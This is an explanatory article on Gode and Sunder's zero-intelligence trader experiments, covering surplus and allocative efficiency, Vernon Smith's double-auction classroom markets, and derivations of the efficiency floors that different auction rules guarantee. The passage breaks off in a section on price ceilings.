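# Zero-intelligence trader experiments and whether market efficiency lies in the rules

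## What is an efficient market, and what was known before 1993?

A zero-intelligence trader is a computer program that buys or sells in a simulated market by naming random prices. The economists Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder introduced these programs in a 1993 experiment. Their traders named prices at random, but never prices that would lose them money, and captured nearly all the available gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of such a market comes mainly from its structure and much less from the intelligence of the people in it. Other economists disagree, and the disagreement depends on how a few terms are defined, starting with "efficient".

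In finance, an efficient market is usually one whose prices reflect the available information. Gode and Sunder instead measured allocative efficiency. A market is efficient in this sense if goods move from the sellers who can supply them most cheaply to the buyers who value them most.

### Values, costs and surplus

Outside the laboratory, nobody can observe what a unit of a good is worth to its buyer, so nobody can say exactly how well a market has performed. Experimenters get around this by privately assigning each buyer a value, which is what a unit of a fictitious good is worth to that buyer, and each seller a cost, which is the least the seller must receive for a unit. A buyer with value v who pays price p earns v − p, and a seller with cost c earns p − c.

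Tubaro (2009), in *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, gives a small example. Buyers want five units, which they value at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Sellers have five units, which cost them 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Sorting the values from high to low gives a demand curve that descends in steps, with buyers wanting one unit at a price of 9.50, three at 5.50 and five at 1.50. Sorting the costs from low to high gives a supply curve that climbs in steps, with sellers offering one unit at 1.50, three at 5.50 and five at 9.50. The curves meet at the competitive equilibrium, with a quantity of three units and a price anywhere from 5 to 6. The units that trade there (values 10, 8 and 6, costs 1, 3 and 5) are called intra-marginal, and the other four (values 4 and 2, costs 7 and 9) are called extra-marginal.

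A single trade creates a joint gain of (v − p) + (p − c), which is v − c. The price drops out, because whatever the buyer pays the seller receives. Adding up all the trades gives the surplus:

surplus = sum of the values of the units bought − sum of the costs of the units sold

The total gain from the three intra-marginal trades is 24 − 9, or 15. If the buyers at 10, 8 and 6 trade with the sellers at 1, 3 and 5 in that order, the gains are 9, 5 and 1. If they trade with the sellers at 5, 1 and 3 instead, the gains are 5, 7 and 3. Both add up to 15, because the total doesn't depend on who trades with whom once the set of traded units is fixed.

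Prices only determine how buyers and sellers divide the total surplus. At a uniform price of 5, the buyers take 9 and the sellers 6, while at 6 the buyers take 6 and the sellers 9. Even if the three trades took place at 2, 7 and 5.50, the surplus would still be 15. High efficiency is therefore no evidence that prices have settled near the equilibrium price.

No other set of trades beats 15. The first pair of units to trade should be the highest value and the lowest cost, which adds 9; the next pair adds 5 and the third adds 1. A fourth pair would add 4 − 7, a loss of 3. Allocative efficiency compares what a market achieved with this maximum:

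allocative efficiency = realised surplus ÷ largest possible surplus

| Values of units bought | Costs of units sold | Surplus | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 8 | 1, 3 | 18 − 4 = 14 | 93% |
| 10, 8, 6 | 1, 3, 5 | 24 − 9 = 15 | 100% |
| 10, 8, 4 | 1, 3, 5 | 22 − 9 = 13 | 87% |
| 10, 8, 6, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 28 − 16 = 12 | 80% |
| 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 30 − 25 = 5 | 33% |

In the first row, the market misses a trade worth 1. In the third, the buyer at 4 takes a unit that should have gone to the buyer at 6, which is a displacement.

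The last row is unusual because nobody in it has to trade at a loss. The buyer at 10 can buy from the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 from the seller at 7, and so on down to the buyer at 2 and the seller at 1. Each trade yields a gain of 1, but two thirds of the possible surplus is lost. The seller at 1, for example, could have supplied the buyer at 10 but supplied the buyer at 2 instead. Avoiding losses is therefore not enough to make a market efficient.

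Pairing does matter indirectly, because early trades determine which later ones are possible. Once the buyers at 10, 8 and 6 have bought from the sellers at 1, 3 and 5, only the buyers at 4 and 2 and the sellers at 7 and 9 are left. None of them can agree on a price, so trading stops with the total gain at its maximum. If the first two trades are instead 10 with 9 and 8 with 7, the low-cost sellers are still available to the buyers at 4 and 2, and trading can continue to the 33% outcome. The total gain therefore depends heavily on how a market brings buyers and sellers together.

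### The double auction

In a double auction, such as a stock exchange, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid meets or exceeds an ask. A continuous double auction executes each trade as soon as this happens. The trade takes place at the price of whichever quote was posted first, a rule Gjerstad and Shachat set out in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Only the highest bid and the lowest ask are available to trade at any moment, as Tubaro explains, so a trader who wants to deal has to improve on the best quote from their own side.

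Suppose the buyer whose value is 10 has bid 7 and the seller whose cost is 9 has asked 9.50, so they do not trade yet. The seller whose cost is 1 then asks 4, which crosses the bid, and the two trade at 7. The buyer earns 3 and the seller earns 6. If the buyer and the first seller had met privately, they might well have agreed on 9.50, because neither would have known about the seller with the much lower cost. In the auction, all quotes are public, although values and costs stay private.

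### Bargaining in pairs and bargaining in public

The corridor resembles a market Edward Chamberlin set up at Harvard in the 1940s. He gave his students values and costs and let them walk about the room, haggling in pairs until they struck a deal or time ran out. He wrote the agreed prices on the blackboard. *E.H. Chamberlin, 'An Experimental Imperfect Market' (1948)* (Hongo, 2025) summarises his 1948 article, "An Experimental Imperfect Market", which reported that prices and trading volumes departed from the supply-and-demand prediction. Gjerstad and Shachat describe the prices as volatile and say that traders captured only a fraction of the available surplus. Chamberlin doubted that the textbook theory described such markets at all, and according to *Industrial Organization Theory and Experimental Economics* he thought his own theory of monopolistic competition would describe them better.

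Berczi (1979) recounts in *Chamberlin's Experimental Markets Revisited* that the volumes were consistently too high. In terms of the example above, any market that trades more than the equilibrium quantity must be trading extra-marginal units and so losing surplus. Chamberlin could explain the high volumes, though they surprised him, but not why average prices were also consistently too low.

Vernon Smith had taken part in one of Chamberlin's experiments, and from 1955 he ran his own. He made two main changes, which were to make the bargaining public and to let the same traders repeat the market. Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, reports ten of these experiments. Each buyer and seller held a card with a private value or cost, and the instructions forbade them to trade at a loss. Anyone could raise a hand and call out a bid or an ask to the whole room,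 and anyone on the other side could accept it. A buyer and seller who traded dropped out for the rest of the period, which lasted five to ten minutes. Then the market reopened with the same cards, for up to six periods.

Prices moved towards the equilibrium in eight of the ten tests, often within a few periods. In the first test the cards would have allowed prices from $0.75 to $3.25, but actual prices stayed between $1.70 and $2.25, around an equilibrium of $2.00. Smith measured the scatter with a coefficient of convergence, the standard deviation of prices around the equilibrium price as a percentage of that price. It fell from 11.8% in the first period to 3.5% in the fifth. The supply and demand curves did not guarantee this result. Smith pointed out that every buyer in that test could, within the rules, have traded with a seller whose cost equalled the buyer's value. Those trades would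 have produced no gains, so efficiency would have been zero.

The 1962 article counts the extra-marginal traders who traded but does not calculate an efficiency ratio. In the first test, one such buyer and one such seller traded in five periods. The count is an imperfect substitute for the ratio because it misses the surplus lost when a high-value buyer fails to find a seller, but it shows that the auction mostly kept out the units that should not trade, which pairwise haggling had failed to do.

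Holt notes that the result surprised economists because the traders were few and knew very little about market conditions, whereas the usual theory of competition assumed large numbers of traders. Holt adds that the result is limited because Smith's buyers bought for final use and could not resell, and laboratory markets for assets that traders can hold and resell perform much worse.

What made Smith's markets work is harder to say, because he had changed two things at once. Public quotation is a rule of the market. Repetition gives the traders a chance to learn, and Smith himself put great weight on it, writing that he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium only through some such learning. His other tests point in both directions:

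- A graduate class in economic theory converged more tightly than any other group, with scatter below 1% from the second period on. When Smith then raised demand, the same class overshot the new equilibrium badly, and two extra-marginal sellers made sales.
- In one test every seller had a cost of $3.10, and prices stuck about 20 cents above it. The traders in these tests earned no money. When Smith repeated the design with cash profits and a suggested bonus of five cents per contract, every trade in the third period took place at $3.10.
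- In another, only sellers could call out prices. This market showed the clearest failure to converge of the ten, and prices moved towards equilibrium as soon as Smith let buyers call out bids as well.

The graduate class and the cash payments suggest that the traders matter, while the sellers-only test suggests that the rules do. But in Smith's account of the sellers-only test, the rule change affected prices partly through what buyers remembered. The first five buyers paid $2.69 or more, saw later buyers pay as little as $2.00, and afterwards refused high offers, which kept prices below equilibrium. These were also single runs with different groups of students, too few to separate the effects of the traders from those of the rules.

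### Random choice within a budget

One issue before Smith's article, the same journal published Gary Becker's theoretical paper on the matter, "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory". Becker argued that the most important prediction about demand hardly depends on whether households maximise anything. He was replying to critics who had long complained that real households do not.

Becker's argument, in *Conducta irracional y teoría económica* (the Spanish translation of his article), starts from households so impulsive that they might as well choose by throwing dice. Each has an income I to spend on two goods, X and Y, and is equally likely to choose any combination that uses it all up. In Peck's (2006) formula, a household that spends a random share α of its income on X, at price p, buys αI/p units. When every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average share is one half, so average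 demand is I/(2p), which falls as p rises. Any other distribution with the same average share gives the same average demand.

Part of that fall occurs because a price rise makes households poorer, but Becker's result holds even when they are compensated. Suppose each household has an income of 100 and both goods cost 5. The average household buys 10 of each. The price of X then doubles to 10, and income rises to 150 so that 10 of each is still just affordable. Households choosing by dice now buy an average of 7.5 units of X and 15 of Y. Demand for X has fallen although no household has compared its options. Becker gets a similar result for inert households, which repeat their past purchases whenever they can. Those that had been buying the most X can no longer afford the same purchases and have to change them.

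Becker concluded that "households may be irrational and yet markets quite rational", and Tubaro names this claim as the original motivation for the zero-intelligence project. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) goes further than Becker would have liked. It treats the budget as a fact about social institutions and attributes the market's order to those institutions, not to individual choice. Gode and Sunder, writing after Becker, did something similar when they called their no-loss constraint a budget constraint, a label their critics reject.

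Becker had shown less than his phrase suggests, though. Sundstrom (2014) warns that a downward-sloping demand curve is not the same as an efficient allocation. Households that choose by throwing dice buy less of a good when its price rises, but Becker's argument doesn't show that the units go to those who value them most. Israel Kirzner also objected at the time, as Langlois (2009) recounts in *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*, that Becker's consumers take prices as given, so some rationality remains in the model. In a double auction, by contrast, the traders have to produce the price themselves with their bids and asks.

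Four decades later, in his Nobel lecture *Constructivist and Ecological Rationality in Economics*, Smith (2002) still held that economists did not understand why these markets work as they do, though they often work with only three or four buyers and as many sellers. He separates the environment (the values that define the possible gains), the institution (the rules for exchanging messages and making contracts) and behaviour (the messages that traders choose to send). Smith's classroom experiments had changed Chamberlin's institution and also given traders time to adapt their behaviour, while Becker had replaced behaviour with dice but had not included an auction. This left open how much of Smith's result came from traders who wanted profits and learned how to get them, and how much a public double auction would deliver with traders who did neither.

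## What did Gode and Sunder do, and what did they find?

The experiment grew out of a course on program trading that Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University. Sunder writes in *The importance of structural rationality* that the press and most investigative reports blamed the 1987 stock market crash on program trading, in which computers place orders automatically. He doubted this because programs that mimicked human intelligence should produce the same prices as people, only faster. He designed the course to learn how a double auction works and what kinds of automated strategy make money in one.

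The students, mostly MBA students, first traded at the keyboard, six as buyers and six as sellers. One seller could sell up to six units, at a cost of $34 for the first and $46 for the second. Supply and demand crossed at a price of $82 to $86. Traders could quote prices from $0 to $200, but prices quickly settled in the low eighties.

Sunder then asked the students to write their strategies as programs. The twelve programs differed greatly from one another and from how the students had traded by hand. Prices started near $100, halfway up the permitted range, and also soon reached the equilibrium range. But they kept jumping, and each trade took many more quotes.

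The students found it hard to program a strategy, and they wanted to compete against one written by their teacher, Sunder. He and Dhananjay Gode, who had worked with him on the trading software, wrote one in a single line of code. Each seller asked for a random price between its cost and 200, and each buyer bid a random price between 0 and its value.

They filled a market with twelve copies of this program. Prices varied more than in the other two markets, but they too ended up close to equilibrium. More surprisingly, efficiency was about 99%, virtually the same as for the students. Both men were convinced that the software had a bug. They spent months checking the programs, parameters and data, and found many bugs, but none changed the result. They presented the work at a conference at the University of Arizona only after simple mathematical models gave similar answers. There they heard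 that the result might be an artefact of the supply and demand curves they had used, so they ran more simulations.

### The design

The published experiment, by Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, covers five markets, each with its own supply and demand schedules. Three populations traded in them:

- ZI-U programs (U for unconstrained), which name any price at all
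- ZI-C programs (C for constrained), which name any price that would not cause them a loss
- graduate students of business

Each market had six buyers and six sellers, although *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2004) mentions a human session with an extra buyer. Traders could hold several units but had to trade them in order, buyers starting with their most valuable unit and sellers with their cheapest. Every quote was for one unit. A trading period lasted four minutes for the students and 30 seconds for the programs, and after each period traders got their original values and costs back. The students could quote whenever they liked. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) explains that the programs had to wait for the computer to pick them at random.

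For the programs, the market ran as follows:

1. Pick a trader at random and have it name a price for its next unit.
2. If the price is a bid at or above the lowest ask, or an ask at or below the highest bid, the two traders deal at the price of the older quote. Delete all other quotes and move both traders on to their next units.
3. If there is no trade, keep the new quote only if it is the best so far on its own side.
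4. Go back to step 1 until the 30 seconds are up.

The two kinds of program differ only in how they name a price in step 1. With v for the value of a buyer's next unit and c for the cost of a seller's next unit, the rules are:

```
ZI-U buyer:   bid = random whole number from 1 to 200
ZI-U seller:  ask = random whole number from 1 to 200

ZI-C buyer:   bid = random whole number from 1 to v
ZI-C seller:  ask = random whole number from c to 200
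```

Each program is equally likely to choose any number in its range. A ZI-U buyer whose unit is worth 90 bids more than 90 in 55% of its attempts, while a ZI-C buyer never does. But the ZI-C buyer is as likely to bid 90, which could leave it with no profit, as to bid 12. Neither program uses past prices or the quotes on display, and neither is designed to seek profit.

Random traders need not choose every price with equal probability. *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Cliff, 2021) describes a trader with an adjustable setting between −1 and +1. At 0 it is a ZI-C trader, and this is the only setting the 1993 experiment covers. As the setting moves towards −1 or +1, the trader's random prices cluster at one extreme of the range, which makes it trade more or less urgently.

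Gode and Sunder did not think people trade like this, and Duffy quotes them as saying that the programs "are not intended as descriptive models of individual behavior". The programs serve as a control. ZI-C traders differ from ZI-U traders only in the no-loss constraint, and replacing them with students adds everything that people bring to a market, including memory, strategy and the wish to make money. The auction rules stay the same throughout, so these comparisons cannot show how much each rule contributes to efficiency. Gode and Sunder examined that question in an analysis published in 1997.

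### Efficiency in the five markets

Average efficiency came out as follows:

| Market | ZI-U | ZI-C | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 99.0% | 100.0% |
| 4 | 48.8% | 98.2% | 99.1% |
| 5 | 86.0% | 97.1% | 90.2% |
| Average | 78.3% | 98.7% | 97.6% |

Duffy points out that the ZI-C average is slightly higher than the students', but that lead comes entirely from Market 5, where the students did unusually badly. In the other four markets the students averaged 99.5% and the ZI-C traders 99.1%. The random traders clearly came very close to the students, but these results don't show that they are better than people.

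The average of 78.3% in the ZI-U column means very little. A random bid and a random ask from 1 to 200 cross about half the time, whatever the units are worth to the traders. Computer traders can make many bids and asks in thirty seconds, so ZI-U traders trade nearly all their units, including those that ought not to trade. Once every unit on both sides has traded, efficiency depends only on the values and costs the experimenter assigned, not on how anyone traded.

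In the five-unit market from the previous section, efficiency falls to 33% if every unit trades, because the extra-marginal units (values 4 and 2, costs 7 and 9) subtract 10 from the maximum surplus of 15. If the extra-marginal values are instead 5 and 4 and the costs are 6 and 7, the competitive equilibrium is still three units at a price between 5 and 6, and the maximum surplus is still 15. But the extra-marginal units now subtract only 13 − 9 = 4, so efficiency is 73%. With extra-marginal values of 4 and 2 and costs of 12 and 14, they subtract 20, and efficiency is −33%.

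An experimenter can therefore make ZI-U traders look nearly as good or as bad as they like by redrawing the supply and demand curves beyond the point where they cross. If every unit traded, the units beyond that point would reduce the surplus by about a tenth of its maximum in Markets 1 and 2, and by about half in Market 4. The benefit of the no-loss constraint varies just as widely, from 9 percentage points in Market 2 to 49 in Market 4. The 20-point difference between the two averages is therefore specific to these five sets of schedules.

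The efficiency of ZI-C traders does hold up across the markets, never falling below 97%. This is the best evidence in the table for Gode and Sunder's case, but it only partly answers the objection they met in Arizona, because five sets of schedules are not many and their own modelling found schedule shapes on which ZI-C traders do noticeably worse.

The ZI-U traders lose surplus when a unit goes to a buyer who values it at less than it cost the seller. The no-loss constraint rules out these trades, because any price would give at least one side a loss. A trader's loss does not in itself make a market less efficient, since prices only divide the gains. If a buyer with a value of 10 pays 15 to a seller with a cost of 1, the buyer loses 5 but the pair still gains 9. The constraint also rules out that payment of 15, which makes no difference to the trade's surplus.

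Niu and Parsons (2018), in *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, give a formula for efficiency that adds up the absolute difference between each trader's price and private value. This works for traders who never lose money, but it would count ZI-U traders' losses as profits, so calculating their efficiency requires signed differences.

### Prices

Gode and Sunder also plotted the price of every trade over six periods. Duffy reproduces the charts for a market with an equilibrium price of 80 and quantity of 24. With ZI-U traders, prices were extremely volatile and showed no sign of converging. This is unsurprising, since the programs' bids and asks don't depend on values or costs. Prices should scatter around 100, the middle of the permitted range, wherever the equilibrium is.

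The ZI-C traders' prices stayed closer to 80 and moved closer still during each period. The students' prices settled down quickly. Looking at the three charts, Sunder says the no-loss constraint accounts for much of the large difference between the ZI-U traders and the students.

ZI-C traders' prices narrow even though the traders cannot learn where the equilibrium is. Duffy's explanation is that the units with the highest values and lowest costs tend to trade first, because their owners draw from the widest ranges of prices. Once those units have traded, the remaining traders draw from narrower ranges.

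In the five-unit example, the first trade can take place at any price from 1 to 10. If the buyer at 10 deals with the seller at 1, the remaining units can trade at prices from 3 to 8. If the buyer at 8 then deals with the seller at 3, the range shrinks to the equilibrium range of 5 to 6. The random traders do not always deal in this order, but they tend towards it. When the next period opens, all the units return and prices can again be anything from 1 to 10.

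Gode and Sunder's claim of convergence rests on a regression. For the first trade in a period, the second, the third and so on, they measured how far prices were from equilibrium. With pₖ for the price of the k-th trade and p* for the equilibrium price, the measure is:

Dₖ = √(average over the periods of (pₖ − p*)²)

They then fitted a straight line, Dₖ = α + βk, to see whether the deviation shrank over the course of a period. Tubaro reports that the slope β was negative and statistically significant, and that the deviation tended towards zero as the number of trades increased.

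A negative slope means that late trades in a period are closer to equilibrium than early ones, but not that prices get closer from one period to the next. If prices started every period equally far from equilibrium and approached it by the end, the market would pass this test every time. Smith's coefficient of convergence gives one figure for each period, so it falls only if the market becomes steadier from one period to the next, as it did in his first test. ZI-C traders cannot produce such a fall because they start every period exactly as they started the one before. This is one reason Gjerstad and Shachat deny that ZI-C prices converge at all.

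### Who gets the profits

An efficient market can still give some traders far more, and others far less, than they would earn in competitive equilibrium. Gode and Sunder measured this with profit dispersion, which Ladley writes as:

profit dispersion = √( Σ (aᵢ − πᵢ)² ÷ n )

Here aᵢ is the profit trader i actually made, πᵢ is the profit trader i would have made at the equilibrium price, and n is the number of traders. If all traders earn their equilibrium profit, the dispersion is zero.

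Take the five-unit market again, with ten traders who have one unit each, and an equilibrium price of 5.50. Suppose that the buyer at 10 deals with the seller at 1 for a price of 2, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 3 for 7, and the buyer at 6 with the seller at 5 for 5.50:

| Trader | Equilibrium profit | Actual profit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer at 10 | 4.50 | 8 | +3.50 |
| Seller at 1 | 4.50 | 1 | −3.50 |
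| Buyer at 8 | 2.50 | 1 | −1.50 |
| Seller at 3 | 2.50 | 4 | +1.50 |
| Buyer at 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Seller at 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The other four traders make nothing, as they would in equilibrium. The squared differences add up to 29, so the dispersion is √(29 ÷ 10), or about 1.70, in a market that is 100% efficient.

When a trade happens away from the equilibrium price, one trader earns more than their equilibrium profit and the other earns less by the same amount. If each trader has one unit and the units that trade are those that would trade at equilibrium, profit dispersion is therefore another measure of how much prices scatter. Random traders should have higher profit dispersion than people whose prices have settled, because random traders' prices are erratic, even if the two markets are equally efficient.

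According to Ladley, dispersion was significantly higher among the ZI-U traders than among either the ZI-C traders or the students. It also tended weakly to fall from one period to the next among the students, but not among the programs. Since the programs have no memory or strategy, the students' use of one or both seemed the likely cause of the decline. The experiment therefore found almost no role for traders' intelligence in efficiency, but some sign of one in how traders divide the gains.

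### What Gode and Sunder concluded

Gode and Sunder write in their abstract that the efficiency of a double auction derives "largely from its structure", independent of the traders' motivation, intelligence or learning. In their conclusion, which Gjerstad and Shachat quote, they name "the market discipline imposed on traders" as the main cause and say that "learning, intelligence, or profit motivation is not necessary". They also write that the effect of human motives and abilities "has a second-order magnitude at best".

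Gode and Sunder call the no-loss constraint "market discipline". As Tubaro explains, they reasoned that the trading institution itself forbids loss-making trades, because traders who made them would be unable to settle their accounts. For their claim to hold, "structure" in the paper's abstract therefore has to include the constraint as well as the auction rules. The difference between the ZI-U and ZI-C columns is an effect of the market if the constraint belongs to the market, but if it belongs to the traders, the difference is evidence that their behaviour matters a great deal.

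The claim about prices is less clear, because Gode and Sunder word it differently in different places. In the passages that Gjerstad and Shachat quote, they first call convergence to the neighbourhood of the equilibrium price "a consequence of the market discipline". Three pages later, they say only that this discipline "plays an important role" in convergence. On the next page, convergence and the extraction of nearly all the surplus both "seem to be consequences of the double auction rules". The second wording fits the evidence best, and it allows for a contribution from memory and learning. The constraint clearly brought prices closer to equilibrium than they had been with the ZI-U traders, and the regression shows prices moving toward equilibrium during a period, but the students' prices were steadier.

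Gode and Sunder also concluded from the efficiency result that Adam Smith's invisible hand can produce rational outcomes for a market as a whole even from "individual irrationality". Sunder has since described the finding in milder terms, as showing that "quite weak forms of individual rationality", far short of maximising anything, can be enough under suitable market rules. He counts avoiding losses as one such form, but adds that a condition this weak is almost indistinguishable from the budget or settlement constraints that markets impose.

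## Why do random bids lead to an efficient allocation?

The 1993 experiment left open how much each rule of the auction contributes to efficiency. Gode and Sunder (1997), in *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient?*, tackled this by keeping the ZI-C traders and adding the rules one at a time, in a market small enough to analyse with pencil and paper. Sunder summarises the analysis, which starts from three ways in which a market can lose surplus:

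- Traders complete loss-making trades. The no-loss constraint prevents this if traders are free to refuse an offer. The analysis takes both for granted, whether the constraint comes from the market or from the trader.
- A buyer and a seller who could both gain never find each other or never agree on a price. Repeated rounds of bids and asks limit this loss.
- An extra-marginal unit displaces an intra-marginal one. Several rules limit this, and most of the analysis is about them.

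Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, give an example of displacement in which one seller has a cost of 7 and two buyers have values of 19 and 13. If the seller trades with the buyer whose value is 13, the gain is 6 instead of a possible 12, so efficiency is 50%. The no-loss constraint cannot prevent this trade because neither party loses money.

Sometimes a later trade recovers part of the loss. If we add a second seller with a cost of 15, the buyer at 19 can buy from this seller for a gain of 4, which raises efficiency to 10 ÷ 12, or 83%. There are then two trades, although the equilibrium quantity is one. Chamberlin's students also traded too much, and displacement followed by recovery is one way this can happen.

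Resale would recover the whole loss, because the buyer at 13 could sell the unit to the buyer at 19. Pennanen (2020), in *Efficient allocations in double auction markets*, proves a similar result in general for goods that traders can divide and trade again. If traders bid without strategy in repeated double auctions, their holdings converge to an allocation where nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Gode and Sunder do not allow resale, so a unit sold to the wrong buyer stays with that buyer. They exclude it because it is often impractical for services, perishable goods and goods whose quality the next buyer cannot judge.

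### Agreeing on a price

The simplest version of the model has one buyer with value 1 and one seller with cost 0. The buyer bids at random between 0 and 1, and the seller asks at random in the same range. The bid is as likely to fall below the ask as above it, so if the auction ends after one round, they trade half the time and expected efficiency is 50%. Each further round halves the chance that they have still not traded:

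efficiency after k rounds = 1 − (1/2)ᵏ

This comes to 75% after two rounds, 94% after four and 99.9% after ten.

Pairs with less to gain need many more rounds. If the buyer's value is v, the seller's cost is c and the highest permitted price is M, the chance that their quotes cross in any one round is:

chance of a trade = (v − c)² ÷ (2v × (M − c))

If a buyer's value is 90, a seller's cost is 70 and the maximum price is 200, as in the 1993 experiment, the pair has only a 1.7% chance of trading in one round. They would need about 40 rounds for an even chance of trading and about 270 for a 99% chance. People would find this tedious, but a program can make that many attempts very quickly. Gode and Sunder note that ZI-C traders complete every profitable trade if given enough time. Sunder suggests that repeated rounds may explain why double auctions are so much more efficient than sealed-bid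 auctions that allow only one round.

Extra rounds of bidding do not help prevent a buyer with a lower value from displacing one with a higher value, though, because each round gives both buyers another chance to trade.

### Priority for the highest bid

Now suppose that the buyer with value 1 has n rivals, each with a value b less than 1, and the seller still has only one unit. If the seller gives it to a buyer picked at random, a rival gets it with probability n/(n + 1). As n grows, this probability approaches 1 and efficiency falls towards b, which is close to zero if the rivals barely want the unit.

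The next two rules are that buyers must honour their bids and that the highest bid wins. Sunder describes them as a price system in its most basic form. The seller doesn't name a price yet and accepts the highest bid.

Each rival bids at random between 0 and b. When there are very many of them, at least one will bid almost exactly b, so the buyer with value 1 has to bid more than b to win. That buyer bids at random between 0 and 1 and therefore loses with probability b. The unit then goes to someone who values it at b, at a cost of 1 − b in surplus:

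expected loss = b × (1 − b)

The loss is largest when b is one half, where it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%. Expected efficiency is therefore at least 75%, whatever value the rivals place on the unit.

Efficiency is higher with fewer rivals. The probability of displacement equals the average highest bid among n rivals, which is b × n/(n + 1). With a single rival this is b/2, so efficiency is never below 87.5%. Giving priority to the highest bid, rather than picking a buyer at random, multiplies the probability of displacement by b for any number of rivals.

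The 75% floor exists because raising b, the rival's value, makes a loss more likely but smaller. If a rival with a value of 0.1 gets the unit, 90% of the surplus is lost, but this rarely happens because the rival can never bid more than 0.1. When many rivals have a value of 0.9, one of them nearly always wins, but only 10% of the surplus is lost.

A bidder in a sealed-bid auction faces a similar trade-off, because a lower bid earns more if it wins but wins less often. ZI-C traders don't weigh this trade-off. The trade-off between the size of a loss and its probability arises only in the market as a whole, because a rival's value limits the rival's bids and also determines how much surplus is lost if the rival wins.

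This depends on the no-loss constraint as well as on the priority rule. If the buyers were ZI-U traders, who bid over the same range whatever the unit is worth to them, the highest bid would be equally likely to come from any of them. One of the n rivals of the buyer with the highest value would win with probability n/(n + 1), just as if the seller had picked a buyer at random. Price priority favours the buyer with the highest value only if bids depend to some extent on values. Besides preventing loss-making trades, the no-loss constraint is the only thing that makes random traders' bids depend on their values.

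What counts as a rule is also somewhat ambiguous. Gode and Sunder point out that the same behaviour could be described as the market giving priority to the highest bid or as sellers choosing it. A simulation produces the same trades under either description. It can therefore show that an auction needs some way of favouring high bids, but not whether this has to be a rule of the exchange.

### Letting the seller ask

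In a double auction, the seller names a price too. Sunder reports that this raises the floor from 75% to 81% in a synchronised double auction, where every trader quotes a price before the market matches the highest bid with the lowest ask. A rival who outbids the buyer with value 1 gets the unit only if the seller has asked for no more than the rival's bid, whereas in the one-sided auction outbidding that buyer is enough.

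Sunder gives the figure without a formula, but it is possible to reconstruct one. Assume again that there are very many rivals, so that their best bid is b, and that the best bid stays in force until someone beats it. Each round can then go one of three ways:

| What happens in the round | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer with value 1 bids more than b | 1 − b | No rival can beat this bid, so the efficient trade will eventually happen |
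| That buyer bids less than b, and the seller asks less than b | b × b = b² | A rival gets the unit |
| That buyer bids less than b, and the seller asks more than b | b × (1 − b) | Nobody trades, and another round follows |

Only the first two outcomes settle who gets the unit, so the probability of displacement is b² ÷ (1 − b + b²). Each displacement still costs 1 − b:

expected loss = b² × (1 − b) ÷ (1 − b + b²)

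The maximum is 19.2%, when b is about 0.64. This leaves a floor of 80.8%, which matches the published figure, although Gode and Sunder may have derived it differently.

The benefit of letting the seller ask varies a great deal with b:

| Rivals' value b | Loss per displacement | Chance of displacement, highest bid wins | Expected loss | Chance of displacement, double auction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
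| 0.10 | 90% | 10% | 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 25% | 19% | 8% | 6% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.64 | 36% | 64% | 23% | 53% | 19% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 75% | 19% | 69% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 10% | 90% | 9% | 89% | 9% |

The double auction nearly eliminates displacement by buyers who value the unit a tenth as much as the right buyer does, but it makes hardly any difference when rivals value it almost as much. The rise in the efficiency floor from 75% to 81% understates the effect on low-value buyers and overstates the effect on close rivals.

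The 50%, 75% and 81% figures also come from markets with different rules and different sources of loss, so they do not form a single progression. The 50% figure reflects losses from missed trades in a market with no rivals and a single round. The 75% figure reflects losses from displacement in an auction where the seller accepts any bid and so cannot miss a trade. Once the seller can ask for a price, the traders can miss trades again, and the 81% floor holds only because they get as many rounds as they need.

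Extra-marginal sellers make little difference to efficiency. In an earlier version of the model, which Sunder also describes, expected efficiency doesn't fall much below 80% even with unlimited extra-marginal traders on both sides. Gode and Sunder explain that extra sellers create another way for the wrong unit to trade, but also give a displaced buyer someone else to buy from, which recovers part of the loss.

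### From a floor of 81% to an average of 99%

ZI-C traders averaged 98.7% efficiency in the 1993 markets, far above any of these floors, partly because the floors describe the worst case, with unlimited rivals who all have the most damaging value. When Gode and Sunder simulated a continuous double auction with a single rival at 0.4, average efficiency was about 91%. Each displacement in that market loses 60% of the surplus, so the rival must have been getting the unit only about 15% of the time.

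Another reason is that traders in the 1993 experiment had to trade their best units first, so a buyer's less valuable units, which are more likely to be extra-marginal, could not compete until the more valuable ones had traded. In 2003, Gode and Sunder tested how much this rule mattered, using supply and demand schedules from an experiment with people. When they kept the schedules the same but gave each unit to a separate trader, efficiency fell. Adding more extra-marginal traders lowered it further.

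The 99% figure therefore depends partly on how the experimenters distributed the units. The floors better indicate what the rules can guarantee, but only for a market with a single unit worth trading. The model does not prove that the same floor holds in a larger market, where one displacement can lead to another.

### Weakening the priority rule

Simulations with a price ceiling test the priority rule more directly. The market in the 2003 article had a seller with a cost of 0 and buyers with values of 1 and 0.4. In textbook theory, any ceiling above 0.4 should make no difference, because the buyer at 1 can still outbid the buyer at 0.4.

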